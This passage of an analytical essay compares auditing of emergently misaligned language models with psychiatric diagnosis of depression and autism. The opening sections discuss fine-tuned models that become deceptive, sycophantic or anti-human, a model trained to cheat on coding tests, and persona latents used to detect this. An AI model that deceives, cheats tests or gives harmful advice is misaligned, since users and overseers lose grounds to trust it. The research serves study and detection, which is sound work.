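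However, the calculation probably overstates the evidence for a single shared trait. Before looking for components, the team subtracted each dataset's average profile, which left mainly the differences between the eight models. Some models changed far more than others. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, perhaps because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of Qwen. A model that hardly responds to training will change little on all eight behaviours, and this alone can create a large shared component even if each behaviour has its own cause.

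Comparisons between individual models support a finer division. Among pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The misalignment rate explained 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Training on bad mathematics gave an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but increased deception by 0.31.

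The spread of misalignment may also depend on how similarly the model represents the prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also examines similarity between representations, and criticizes the original appeal to a "malicious persona" as vague. If this is right, "broad" misalignment affects answers to some questions much more than others, and an average across questions doesn't show which ones.

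### A common cause or a common style

A latent that becomes more active in every misaligned model could represent a common cause, such as playing a malicious character, which leads the model to lie, threaten and give dangerous advice. Or it could represent a common style, such as sarcasm or menace, that appears in all of those replies. Most of OpenAI's ten latents concern sarcasm or fiction, so the second explanation is plausible. Steering alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a model that adopts a villain's style will probably also say villainous things.

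The effect of steering can also depend on the character the model is already playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), one direction raised ratings of evil from 3.14 to 4.9 when the prompt set up an evil character. With the ordinary assistant, the rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. The direction strengthened whichever character was active and contained no fixed "evil" content.

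Nadaf separated speaker from style by keeping the text constant. The Qwen model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. The differences in activation gave a four-dimensional "persona subspace" for each of four domains, including code and medicine. The overlap between two such subspaces is

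‖UᵀV‖² / k

Here the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, k is the number of dimensions in each subspace, and ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared cosines between the columns. Identical subspaces score 1, and random ones score k divided by the number of dimensions in the activation space, which is 4/5,120 or about 0.0008. The four domains had an average overlap of 0.51. The part they shared had an overlap of only 0.18 with a subspace built the same way from contrasts in style, so persona and style are related but distinct.

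Nadaf then blocked the persona subspace while fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, but blocking a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned, while adding a random vector produced no misaligned replies. Blocking the persona subspace only after fine-tuning removed about a third of the misalignment, so the subspace seems to matter more for learning the trait than for expressing it.

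This is the best evidence for a common cause, but the intervention also removed the narrow behaviour, the bad advice that the model had been trained to give. Perhaps the model could no longer learn to portray a bad adviser at all, and so had learned nothing that could spread to other behaviours. The random subspace is also a weak comparison. Blocking the style subspace during training would show whether style is enough to account for the effect.

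A further test would vary harm and style independently:

| | Sinister or sarcastic wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | A villain recommends a fatal dose | A polite reply recommends a fatal dose |
| Sound advice | A villain recommends the correct dose | A polite reply recommends the correct dose |

A latent for harmful intent should be active across the top row, and a latent for style should be active down the first column. Researchers could then steer with the latent and measure choices that cannot express style, such as multiple-choice answers or which files an agent deletes.

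Results from Vetter and colleagues bear on both explanations. They retrieved web documents that strongly activated the misalignment latents, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the team had turned them into questions and answers. The team also had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these new pairs, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's replies were misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Both the subject matter and the form or phrasing of the text therefore contribute.

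### What a broad latent can detect

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and this model shows both the value and the limits of a broad latent. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive, for instance by more often giving confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. The toxic persona latent was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, so monitoring it could have given warning of a problem that the main test missed.

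The latent would not have revealed the problem. Raising it in the original GPT-4o did not increase false answers about tools, but raising a separate latent for characters who deceive each other did. Steering can also affect a model's words and actions differently, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found for rhetoric and strategy, so a change in tone does not reliably indicate a change in conduct.

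Retraining can weaken a broad trait without removing the original fault. When the OpenAI team retrained the insecure-code model on good health advice, its misalignment score fell to 0.5% within 35 training steps. By the end of retraining, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. Activation of the toxic persona latent had also fallen, though not to its original level. An auditor can use such a latent to decide which new versions of a model to investigate, but should test directly for deception and for the fault in the training data before calling a model repaired.

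## Depression: a diagnosis that clinicians often disagree about

Psychiatrists have spent decades testing whether a broad diagnosis describes a single condition, and major depression is among the diagnoses they have studied most. Major depression, like broad misalignment, covers many signs that tend to occur together, though this comparison is an inference.

### Five symptoms out of nine

To be diagnosed with major depression under the DSM, a patient must have at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms, sad mood and loss of interest. The other seven are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, restless or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and thoughts of death or suicide.

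Two patients with five symptoms each must share at least one, because the list has only nine, but they may share only one. For example, both might have fatigue, but one also has sad mood, poor appetite, disturbed sleep and slowed movement, while the other has loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration and suicidal thoughts. If the shared symptom were disturbed sleep, the two might have nothing in common, since insomnia and sleeping too much both count. According to the British Psychological Society's *Depression*, separating combined symptoms like this one gives about 20 distinct symptoms.

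Fried and Nesse counted the combinations of symptoms that patients had in STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* (Fried, 2015) reports that they found 1,030 distinct symptom profiles among 3,703 patients, an average of 3.6 patients per profile. The most common profile described only 1.8% of patients. Fried considers this hidden variety one of the main reasons research on the genetics and treatment of depression has made so little progress.

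The number of symptom profiles depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the symptoms. Nine yes-or-no symptoms allow only 512 combinations, so Fried and Nesse must have used a longer list. *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample* used a standard nine-item questionnaire and found 167 profiles among roughly 2,000 people with raised scores. Eight profiles covered 55.6% of these people, and a quarter had all nine symptoms.

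The STAR*D count shows that the diagnosis gives little information about which symptoms a patient has. It also does not prove that there are many illnesses, because a single disease can produce many profiles. If 3,703 patients all had a disease that produced each of 12 symptoms independently with a probability of one half, about 2,400 of the 4,096 possible combinations would appear in the sample.

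Some of the variety in STAR*D may come from how the trial recorded symptoms. A clinician checked patients against the DSM criteria before they entered the trial. When *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* applied the criteria to the patients' own questionnaire answers, only 2,498 of 3,717 qualified, so about a third had the diagnosis according to a clinician but not according to the questionnaire.

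Dividing depression into subtypes does not seem to produce more uniform groups of patients. The DSM lets clinicians specify that a depression is "melancholic" or "atypical", and each label has its own list of symptoms. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* counted symptom profiles among STAR*D patients and found no evidence that these subgroups were more uniform than depressed patients overall. The extra symptoms gave patients more ways to differ. An auditor who divides "deception" into types, but defines each type by a new checklist of latents, could also end up with groups that are no more uniform, although this is an inference.

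### Two clinicians, one patient

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested how often clinicians agreed on its diagnoses. Researchers at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada screened consecutive patients and randomly assigned each to two clinicians, who saw the patient on separate occasions. The clinicians, who did not know about earlier diagnoses, interviewed patients in their usual way and then went through the criteria on a computerized checklist. The table shows some of the kappas (agreement corrected for chance) from *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013).

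| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (proposed) | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.19 |

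A kappa of 0.28 is easier to picture as a probability. If each clinician gives the diagnosis to a share p of patients, the chance that a second clinician will confirm a positive diagnosis is

p + κ(1 − p)

About 30% of patients at the four sites that tested the depression diagnosis received it. The chance that a second clinician confirms a depression diagnosis is therefore 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about 50%. For PTSD, which had a prevalence of about 44%, the chance is about 82%.

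Regier and colleagues point to comorbidity to explain the result for depression. DSM-5 had left the criteria unchanged, so new wording cannot be the cause. At the Houston site, for example, clinicians saw 43 patients twice in the group recruited for PTSD, and 26 of them received a diagnosis of depression from at least one clinician. If one clinician diagnoses both disorders and the other attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree about PTSD but disagree about depression. DSM-III had avoided much of this problem with a strict hierarchy, in which a diagnosis such as schizophrenia ruled out those ranked below it. Later editions removed many of those rules because they hid useful information about patients.

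How clinicians interview patients also matters. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people answered a fixed series of questions twice. Seventeen met the criteria for major depression both times, 37 met them neither time and six met them once, which gives a kappa of 0.77. Generalized anxiety disorder had a kappa of 0.71. The comparison with the field trials is rough, because the sample was small and the interview asked about symptoms at any point in a person's life. It still suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what clinicians ask and how they weigh the answers.

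Regier and colleagues also observe that several diagnoses did well after DSM-5 had made them broader or more dimensional, such as major neurocognitive disorder, which combined several earlier diagnoses. Breadth alone cannot make a diagnosis reliable, since depression is also broad and clinicians often disagree about it. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder had the worst result. It was a new category between two existing ones that clinicians already found hard to apply. This suggests that a label such as "flattering agreement", placed between praise and sycophantic agreement, could be less reliable than either.

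### How much agreement is enough

The dispute over these numbers began before the results were out. In January 2012, Helena Kraemer and other leaders of the DSM-5 project wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They argued that psychiatry should not have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Their examples included diagnosing anaemia by looking at the lining of the eyelid (0.36 to 0.60) and findings from pelvic examinations (0.07 to 0.26). In Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012), Kraemer added that rare diagnoses are especially hard to make reliably, because moderate noise can overwhelm a weak signal.

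Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that researchers had traditionally considered kappas below 0.4 poor. Spitzer and Williams had run the DSM-III field trials, where the overall kappa for the main clinical disorders was 0.66 in the comparable group of patients. They also pointed out that the medical examples did not set a standard. One of these, a study of skin infections in children, found kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 and called that agreement "poor".

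The DSM-5 team replied that the older trials had probably overstated agreement. Clinicians in the DSM-III trials chose which patients to include, and nobody checked that the two clinicians had worked independently. Most diagnoses also had very small samples. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, but each was based on three cases or fewer.

This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with DSM-III, but not a reason to accept 0.28. Psychiatric Times' *A Response to "How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?"* (2012) makes the stronger complaint that the project fell behind schedule and dropped a planned second round of trials, in which working groups would have rewritten unreliable criteria and tested them again. Whatever one calls a low kappa, the useful response is to find out why raters disagree, then revise the criteria and retest them.

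By the time Regier and colleagues published the results, they called scores from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Across adults and children, 14 of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough estimates scored at least 0.40, and only five scored at least 0.60. Psychiatric News (2012) quotes the chair of the DSM-5 task force on the "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses". Psychiatric Times defends an older standard with a minimum of 0.6, which most of the same diagnoses fail to meet.

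### What a cut-off costs

Some disagreement arises even when people give nearly the same answers twice, because a small change can move a patient across the threshold. Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger (2022) illustrate this in *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* with 288 children whose parents rated the nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 twice, one or two weeks apart. The total score had a reliability of 0.83. Scoring each symptom only as present or absent lowered the total's reliability to 0.74. The diagnosis based on those symptoms had a kappa of 0.44, and only 34.6% of the children who qualified the first time qualified again.

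Kappa and the statistic for the scores (an intraclass correlation) are not directly comparable, but a fall is what we should expect. If normally distributed scores from two occasions have a correlation of 0.83 and we split both at the median, the kappa between the resulting categories is

(2/π) × arcsin(0.83) ≈ 0.62

No parent or clinician has to change their mind about the criteria for this to happen.

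A cut-off also weakens a measure's relationship with everything else. Let X be a normally distributed score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let D be +1 for people above the median and −1 for people below it. The correlation between X and D is the average of X × D, which is the average size of X regardless of sign:

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

If an outcome rises in a straight line with X and the two have a correlation of r, the outcome's correlation with D is therefore about 0.80r. For example, a correlation of 0.50 between depression scores and days off work would fall to 0.40 after a median split.

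The loss is larger when the category is rare. If a share p of people fall above the cut-off, which lies z standard deviations above the mean, the fraction of the correlation that remains is

φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

Here φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off. The table also shows roughly how many more cases a study would need to detect the same relationship. This number depends on one over the square of that fraction.

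| Share above the cut-off | Correlation kept | Sample needed, relative to the full score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 73% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 58% | 2.9 times |
| 1% | 27% | 14 times |

Real data agree reasonably well with this calculation. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011), in *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology*, combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants. On average, continuous measures were 15% more reliable than discrete ones and 37% more valid (more strongly related to other relevant measures). The advantage held across types of sample and disorder, with little sign of exceptions. A 37% increase in a correlation cuts the required sample almost in half (1/1.37² ≈ 0.53). This increase is also close to what the table implies for a cut-off that separates the top quarter from everyone else.

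These results favour recording a score, but they do not prove that depression is a dimension. Even if depression were a real category that clinicians could detect only imperfectly, a patient with nine symptoms would be more likely to have it than a patient with five, so the symptom count would still predict outcomes better than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

Hinshaw (2022) argues in *Psychological problems, biomedical models, and stigma* that doctors often still need a yes-or-no decision. The data may not show where to put the threshold. Lahey, who helped analyse the DSM-IV trials for disruptive behaviour in children, recalls that impairment rose in a straight line with the number of symptoms, so the researchers had to choose an arbitrary level of impairment to set the symptom threshold.

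The evidence from depression suggests that auditors should ask raters to score how deceptive a transcript is on a scale, use those scores to train and evaluate probes, and apply a threshold only when somebody has to decide whether to raise an alarm. If 1% of transcripts count as deceptive, yes-or-no labels could discard most of the information in the scores. This assumes that deceptiveness is a matter of degree.

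### Looking for a natural break

The American psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues developed taxometric analysis to test whether a set of symptoms reflects a hidden category, which they called a taxon, or a continuous dimension. The method looks for the pattern that a mixture of two groups would produce in the relationships between symptoms.

One version sorts people by a first symptom, divides them into slices from low to high, and calculates the covariance of two other symptoms within each slice. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that a depressed group scores two points higher than everyone else on both poor sleep and guilt, and that the two symptoms are unrelated within each group. In a slice where a share q of people belong to the depressed group, the covariance is

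q(1 − q) × 2 × 2

The covariance is 0.19 when 5% of the slice belongs to the group, 1.00 when half does, and 0.19 again at 95%, so it peaks where the two groups mix most evenly. If depression is a dimension, there are no groups to mix, so the curve has no such peak.

Researchers used to judge these curves by eye. Since 2007, most have used an index that compares the real curve with curves from two simulated datasets, one with a category and one with a dimension:

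index = distance from dimensional curve / (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

An index value above 0.55 favours a category, a value below 0.45 favours a dimension, and anything between is ambiguous. In simulations with known answers, averaging the index across several procedures gave the correct answer 99.4% of the time.

In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) collected 317 findings that used the index. About 76% favoured a dimension, 17% favoured a category and 8% were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. Mental disorders did not look significantly more categorical than personality traits and other normal differences (0.42 against 0.36).

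Mood disorders, anxiety disorders and personality disorders were consistently dimensional. Some studies of depression had found a category, but more had found a dimension. No group of disorders was clearly categorical. The averages for eating disorders, substance use and childhood disorders were just above 0.5, but too uncertain to favour either answer.

Haslam and colleagues then looked for conditions where most findings supported a category and separate research groups had replicated the result. Six psychological candidates remained: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia. The evidence for them is thin, since five of the six had only one successful replication, and for paedophilia the categorical findings outnumbered the others by only four to three.

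The method made a large difference. Among 185 findings that did not use the index, 57.8% favoured a category. The contrast was clearest in research on schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia, where 29 of 33 findings favoured a category without the index, but only one of 11 did with it. An earlier review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012), found that 38.9% of published conclusions were categorical. After adjusting for the quality of the studies, it estimated that the true figure was 14%.

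Haslam and colleagues doubt that the results arose because samples contained too few members of rare categories for the method to detect those categories. Larger samples did not produce more categorical findings, and for mental disorders the average index was almost the same in clinical samples (0.40), where cases are common, as in community samples (0.41).

The index only tests whether depression is categorical or dimensional, so a dimensional result does not show how many dimensions there are. Sadness, fatigue and poor sleep could each vary continuously and have different causes. Taxometric results can therefore be evidence against a boundary around depression without showing that depression is a single condition.

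### When the sample creates the break

The way researchers recruit people can also produce a false category. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated data in which a trait was normally distributed and three symptoms measured it with some noise. People in the top 1% received a diagnosis. The sample combined 1,000 people from the general population with another 1,000 who all had the diagnosis, as in a study that recruits patients separately.

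In 1,000 repetitions, the median index was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every run gave the wrong answer. A standard clustering method also selected two clusters over one. When the team drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median index fell to 0.47, which leans towards a dimension but officially counts as ambiguous. This suggests that the method is less dependable than the 99.4% figure implies, at least when symptoms are strongly correlated.

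Published work shows the same pattern. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. Categories appeared in 20 of the 31 analyses that probably mixed separately recruited groups, compared with 8 of the other 54. All five studies of ADHD as a disorder supported a dimension. Nearly all the studies that treated autism as a category had mixed their samples, which weakens autism's place among Haslam and colleagues' six candidates.

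Haslam and colleagues found no reliable link between mixed samples and the index, so the size of this bias across psychiatry is uncertain. But mixing cannot explain why most studies of depression found a dimension, because it makes a dimension look like a category, not the reverse.

The sycophancy experiment with no intermediate characters had a similar weakness, and a test of deception that used only clearly honest and clearly deceptive replies would presumably have it too. To look for a real boundary, an auditor would need to sample replies from ordinary use without selecting them by how deceptive they are, so that half-truths and evasions appear at their natural rate. Because deception is probably rare, the sample would have to be large. Toffalini and colleagues worry about missing a category even in samples of about 600 children, fewer than 60 of whom would have had a language impairment.

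## Autism: four diagnoses merged into one, and new subgroups since

Taxometric studies of autism test whether a natural boundary separates autistic people from the rest of the population. Psychiatrists have had as much trouble deciding how to divide autism itself. DSM-IV (1994) had four autism diagnoses. DSM-5 merged them into one in 2013, and researchers are now proposing new subgroups.

| DSM-IV diagnosis | Typical picture |
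|---|---|
| Autistic disorder | Social and communication difficulties with repetitive behaviour, beginning before age 3 |
| Asperger's disorder | Social difficulties and repetitive behaviour, without delays in early language or thinking |
| Childhood disintegrative disorder | Marked loss of skills after at least two years of normal development |
| Pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS) | Autistic features that fit none of the other diagnoses |

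The labels overlapped in practice. *Autism Spectrum Disorder Versus Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that clinicians often called Asperger's disorder "high-functioning" autistic disorder, and also gave the Asperger's label to people with unusual behaviour but no severe autistic features.

### Diagnoses that depended on the clinic

*A multisite study of the clinical diagnosis of different autism spectrum disorders* (Lord et al., 2012) compared how 12 university clinics used three of these labels, leaving out the very rare disintegrative disorder. All 2,102 children and adolescents in the study had met autism spectrum criteria on two standard instruments, a parent interview and a structured observation of the child. Clinicians then weighed all the information and chose the diagnosis that fitted best.

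Test scores had similar distributions at all the sites, but the diagnoses did not. For each site, the team built a classification tree, which uses a series of cut-offs to predict the clinicians' diagnoses. Sites differed in how much weight they gave to verbal IQ, language level and core symptoms, and in the cut-offs they used.

Each child attended only one site, so the study does not give a kappa for pairs of clinicians. The sites' patients could have differed in ways the tests missed, but because their scores were similar, such differences probably do not explain most of the variation.

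Clinicians agree much better about the spectrum as a whole than about its subtypes, with a kappa of 0.69 for the spectrum in the DSM-5 field trials. They can agree well on the broad diagnosis and poorly on subtypes even if nobody makes a measurement error. Suppose two clinics assess the same 100 children, and both identify the same 50 as autistic. Their kappa for the spectrum is 1. They also obtain the same verbal IQ score for each child, but one clinic diagnoses Asperger's in autistic children who score above 100, and the other in those who score above 115. If 20 of the autistic children score above 100 and 8 of those score above 115, the clinics assign the same subtype to 38 of the 50. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.84, or about 0.57, so kappa for the subtypes is 0.44.

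Merging the subtypes removes this disagreement, but it also discards the information about verbal IQ. In NewYork-Presbyterian's *Diagnoses of Autism Spectrum Disorders Vary Widely Across Clinics*, Lord recommends keeping that information by reporting results from agreed tests and scales instead of subcategories. If two audit teams agreed that a transcript was deceptive but not on whether to call it evasion or omission, they could record what information the model had and what it left out. This is an inference from the clinical evidence.

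An unreliable label can still be informative, because inconsistent labelling reduces the measured difference between two groups but does not necessarily eliminate it. *Investigating the borders of autism spectrum disorder* reviewed 81 studies covering 6,644 children with PDD-NOS, a label with low reliability. On average, these children had milder autism and fewer associated disorders than children with autistic disorder, except for schizophrenia and mood disorders.

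### A broader name with stricter criteria

DSM-5 did keep some of the detail. Clinicians rate severity on three levels, according to how much support a person needs, and record any intellectual or language impairment separately. They can also diagnose ADHD alongside autism, which DSM-IV had ruled out.

The merged diagnosis was nevertheless harder for some people to qualify for. DSM-IV's autistic disorder required at least six of 12 criteria, including at least two for social interaction, one for communication and one for repetitive behaviour. There are 2,027 combinations of criteria that meet this rule. DSM-5 requires all three of its social-communication criteria and at least two of its four for repetitive behaviour, which allows 11 combinations. Each DSM-5 criterion is broader, so the drop in combinations overstates how much stricter the diagnosis became. Still, someone with few repetitive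 behaviours could have PDD-NOS under DSM-IV and not qualify for the merged diagnosis under DSM-5. A new diagnosis, social communication disorder, covers some of these people.

Estimates of how many people would still qualify for a diagnosis vary widely. *The Diagnosis of Autism* describes an early study by McPartland and colleagues that found a large drop, but that study applied draft criteria to old records from the DSM-IV field trial. *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder* cites several studies in which 50% to 75% of people kept their diagnosis, with the largest losses among those with Asperger's or PDD-NOS. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which 92% of people with Asperger's kept theirs.

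The old subtype explains some of the variation in how many people lose their diagnosis under DSM-5. In *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study*, a Dutch study of children referred to clinics, 92% of those with autistic disorder met the provisional DSM-5 criteria, compared with four out of five with Asperger's and only 16% of those with PDD-NOS. A sample with many PDD-NOS cases will therefore show a much larger share losing the diagnosis.

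These figures estimate who would qualify at a new assessment, not how many people lost a diagnosis. Under DSM-5, clinicians should give the new diagnosis to anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's or PDD-NOS. The risk of not qualifying therefore fell mainly on people assessed later. *Autism in DSM-5* warned in 2013 that narrower criteria could greatly affect who is eligible for services.

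Others objected to losing the name. Many people had built an identity and a community around "Asperger's", and a diagnosis of autism could lead a school or employer to expect very different needs. The ICD-10 kept the label for some years, but the ICD-11 merged the subtypes too.

### Four groups from 239 traits

In 2013, critics complained that the new category might be too narrow. Diagnoses have since risen rapidly, and researchers now worry more about how much it covers. Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, looked for subgroups without starting from the old diagnoses. They used data on 239 traits in 5,392 autistic children aged 4 to 18, drawn from three questionnaires and an early-development form that parents completed.

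Their method, a mixture model, assumes that the children come from a fixed number of classes, each with its own typical distribution of every trait. It estimates those distributions, then calculates the probability that a child belongs to class k:

P(k | answers) = πₖ × P(answers | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ × P(answers | j)

Here πₖ is the share of children in class k. Suppose a child's answers are six times as likely in a class with 10% of the children as in one with 34%, and practically impossible in every other class. The probability that the child belongs to the smaller class is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.34), or 64%, and the child goes into that class along with children whose probability is 99%.

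To choose the number of classes, the researchers compared models with up to 12 classes on several measures of fit, but found no single clear indicator of the best number. They settled on four partly because clinicians found the four-class model the easiest to interpret.

| Class | Share | Compared with other autistic children |
|---|---|---|
| Social/behavioural | 37% | More core autistic traits, attention problems, disruptive behaviour and anxiety, but no developmental delays |
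| Moderate challenges | 34% | Fewer difficulties in all seven areas measured |
| Mixed, with developmental delay | 19% | More delays, a mixture of higher and lower core traits, less ADHD, anxiety and depression |
| Broadly affected | 10% | More difficulties in all seven areas |

These classes do not correspond to the DSM-IV subtypes. Asperger's and autistic disorder differed mainly in early language and thinking, whereas attention and anxiety also help to define the new classes. The new classes are also assigned differently, by a formula that gives the same answer for the same questionnaire at every clinic. The site effects that Lord and colleagues found therefore cannot arise at that step, although parents can still differ in how they fill in the forms.

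The solution was stable when the team refitted the model from many random starting points, a test that feature dictionaries often fail, and when they refitted it on random halves of the sample. But the classes in a stable solution may not be natural groups. As Toffalini and colleagues point out, clustering methods impose categories on data and do not test whether any exist. "Moderate challenges" and "Broadly affected" look much like opposite ends of a severity scale. The other two classes differ in the kind of difficulty as well as the amount, so one scale would not describe all four.

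### Testing the groups against other evidence

Litman and colleagues checked the classes against three kinds of evidence. The first was medical history, which the model had not used. For instance, diagnoses of ADHD, anxiety and depression were more common in the Social/behavioural class, and diagnoses of language delay and intellectual disability were more common in the class with developmental delay. They acknowledge that this evidence is not fully independent, because a child whose parents report attention problems on a questionnaire is also more likely to have an ADHD diagnosis.

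They then compared the classes with those in the Simons Simplex Collection, a separate group of families that clinicians had assessed in detail. Across 108 traits available in both datasets, the class profiles from 861 children in the collection had a correlation of 0.927 with the original profiles. No comparison with shuffled data produced a correlation as high. This is much better than the record of the old subtypes, but it doesn't show that there are gaps between the classes, because profiles would also recur from one city to the next if a continuous measure such as blood pressure were divided into four bands.

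The genetic evidence is the most independent, because no genetic data went into the model. Children in the Broadly affected class had 1.66 times as many damaging new mutations (ones that neither parent carries) as their non-autistic siblings, compared with 1.17 times in the Social/behavioural class. Only the class with developmental delay had a significant excess of rare damaging inherited variants. Mutations in the class with developmental delay tended to affect genes that are most active before and shortly after birth, while those in the Social/behavioural class affected genes that are more active later. This fits the Social/behavioural children's later diagnoses and nearly normal early milestones.

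Robins and Guze would have recognized these genetic differences as validation from outside the symptoms. But Kendell and Jablensky's objection still applies, since tall and short people also differ genetically without a boundary between them. The contrast between new and inherited mutations in the two classes with delays is harder to explain with a single severity scale, but several dimensions could produce it.

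Some of the genetic results are also tentative. Only 145 children from the Broadly affected class had the data for the mutation analysis. The team counted some results, including the excess of new mutations in the Social/behavioural class, as significant at a false discovery rate of 10%, meaning that up to about one in ten such findings could be false.

Toffalini and colleagues propose a stricter standard: researchers should accept a subtype only if it predicts later outcomes or response to treatment better than severity and other known factors do. Litman and colleagues leave differences in treatment response to future research. By inference, the same standard would suit groups of deceptive transcripts, with a simple deception score in place of severity.

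### Proposals to split the spectrum again

Studies using other data have found different groups. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *How many autism subtypes are there?* (2026) lists studies from that year reporting two, three and four subtypes, and criticizes news coverage for almost never mentioning how little they agree. Some of the disagreement is expected because the studies measure different things. *Identifying Unique Subgroups of Emotional and Behavioral Presentations* (2026) also found four groups, but it clustered young people by emotional and behavioural problems and combined a hospital sample with a community one. Recruiting the two samples separately could have helped create groups.

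Frith (2026), in *Autism spectrum disorder*, proposes dividing autism by age at diagnosis and argues that people diagnosed late may belong to a different category altogether. Frith cites Swedish data on nearly 3 million people. Males outnumbered females by about 3 to 1 among those diagnosed before age 15, but the ratio approached 1 to 1 among those diagnosed later.

Genetic evidence gives the proposal some support. *Uncovering the Role of Biological Sex in the Divergent Genetic Profiles* (2026) estimates a genetic correlation of 0.42 between early- and late-diagnosed autism, where 1 would mean that the same common variants influence both in the same way. Late-diagnosed autism had a higher genetic correlation with depression (0.57) than with early-diagnosed autism, whose correlation with depression was 0.12.

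But age at diagnosis also depends on who gets referred. If clinicians overlook autistic girls, the sex ratio will be more even among people diagnosed later, even if autism is a single condition. If adults often come for an autism assessment after treatment for depression, the late group will carry more genetic risk for depression. Frith challenges the simplest version of this explanation by citing Zhang and colleagues, who found that the genetics of late-diagnosed autism were not just those of early-diagnosed autism and mental illness added together.

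The National Autistic Society's *Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper* (2026) calls ideas about subtypes "entirely theoretical" and without clinical value at present. That is a reasonable objection to changing diagnoses now. But according to epocrates, a medical reference service, Frith also has a practical concern, that the autism label can leave treatable problems such as anxiety and depression unaddressed.

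A second proposal puts autistic people with the greatest needs in their own group. In 2021, a *Lancet* commission introduced "profound autism" as an administrative term for people who need round-the-clock access to an adult. Researchers then defined it in so many ways that estimates of the share of autistic people it covers ranged from 11% to 58%, according to *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism* (Siegel, Lord and colleagues, 2026). Siegel and colleagues surveyed clinicians, researchers, caregivers and autistic people, and 76% of 78 respondents accepted a common definition. It requires a need for adult supervision, daily living skills well below age level, and either an IQ below 50 or very limited speech. Agreement on the wording does not show that clinicians will agree on which children meet the definition. Only two of the 70 respondents in the first round identified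 as autistic.

The definition of profound autism greatly affects how many children meet it. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates that nearly 17% of autistic 8-year-olds have profound autism, down from 27% in 2023, partly because the agency added a requirement for poor daily living skills.

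Kapp (2023), in *Profound Concerns about "Profound Autism"*, objects that such labels underestimate people who speak little, many of whom can communicate with a responsive partner and show more ability on nonverbal tests. This affects the definition as well as people's dignity, because an IQ score below 50 may partly reflect an unsuitable test. The argument for the term is practical. Siegel and colleagues hope it will bring more of these people into research, which often leaves them out, and it could do so even if there is no natural boundary at an IQ of 50.

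## Personality disorder: from types to severity and traits

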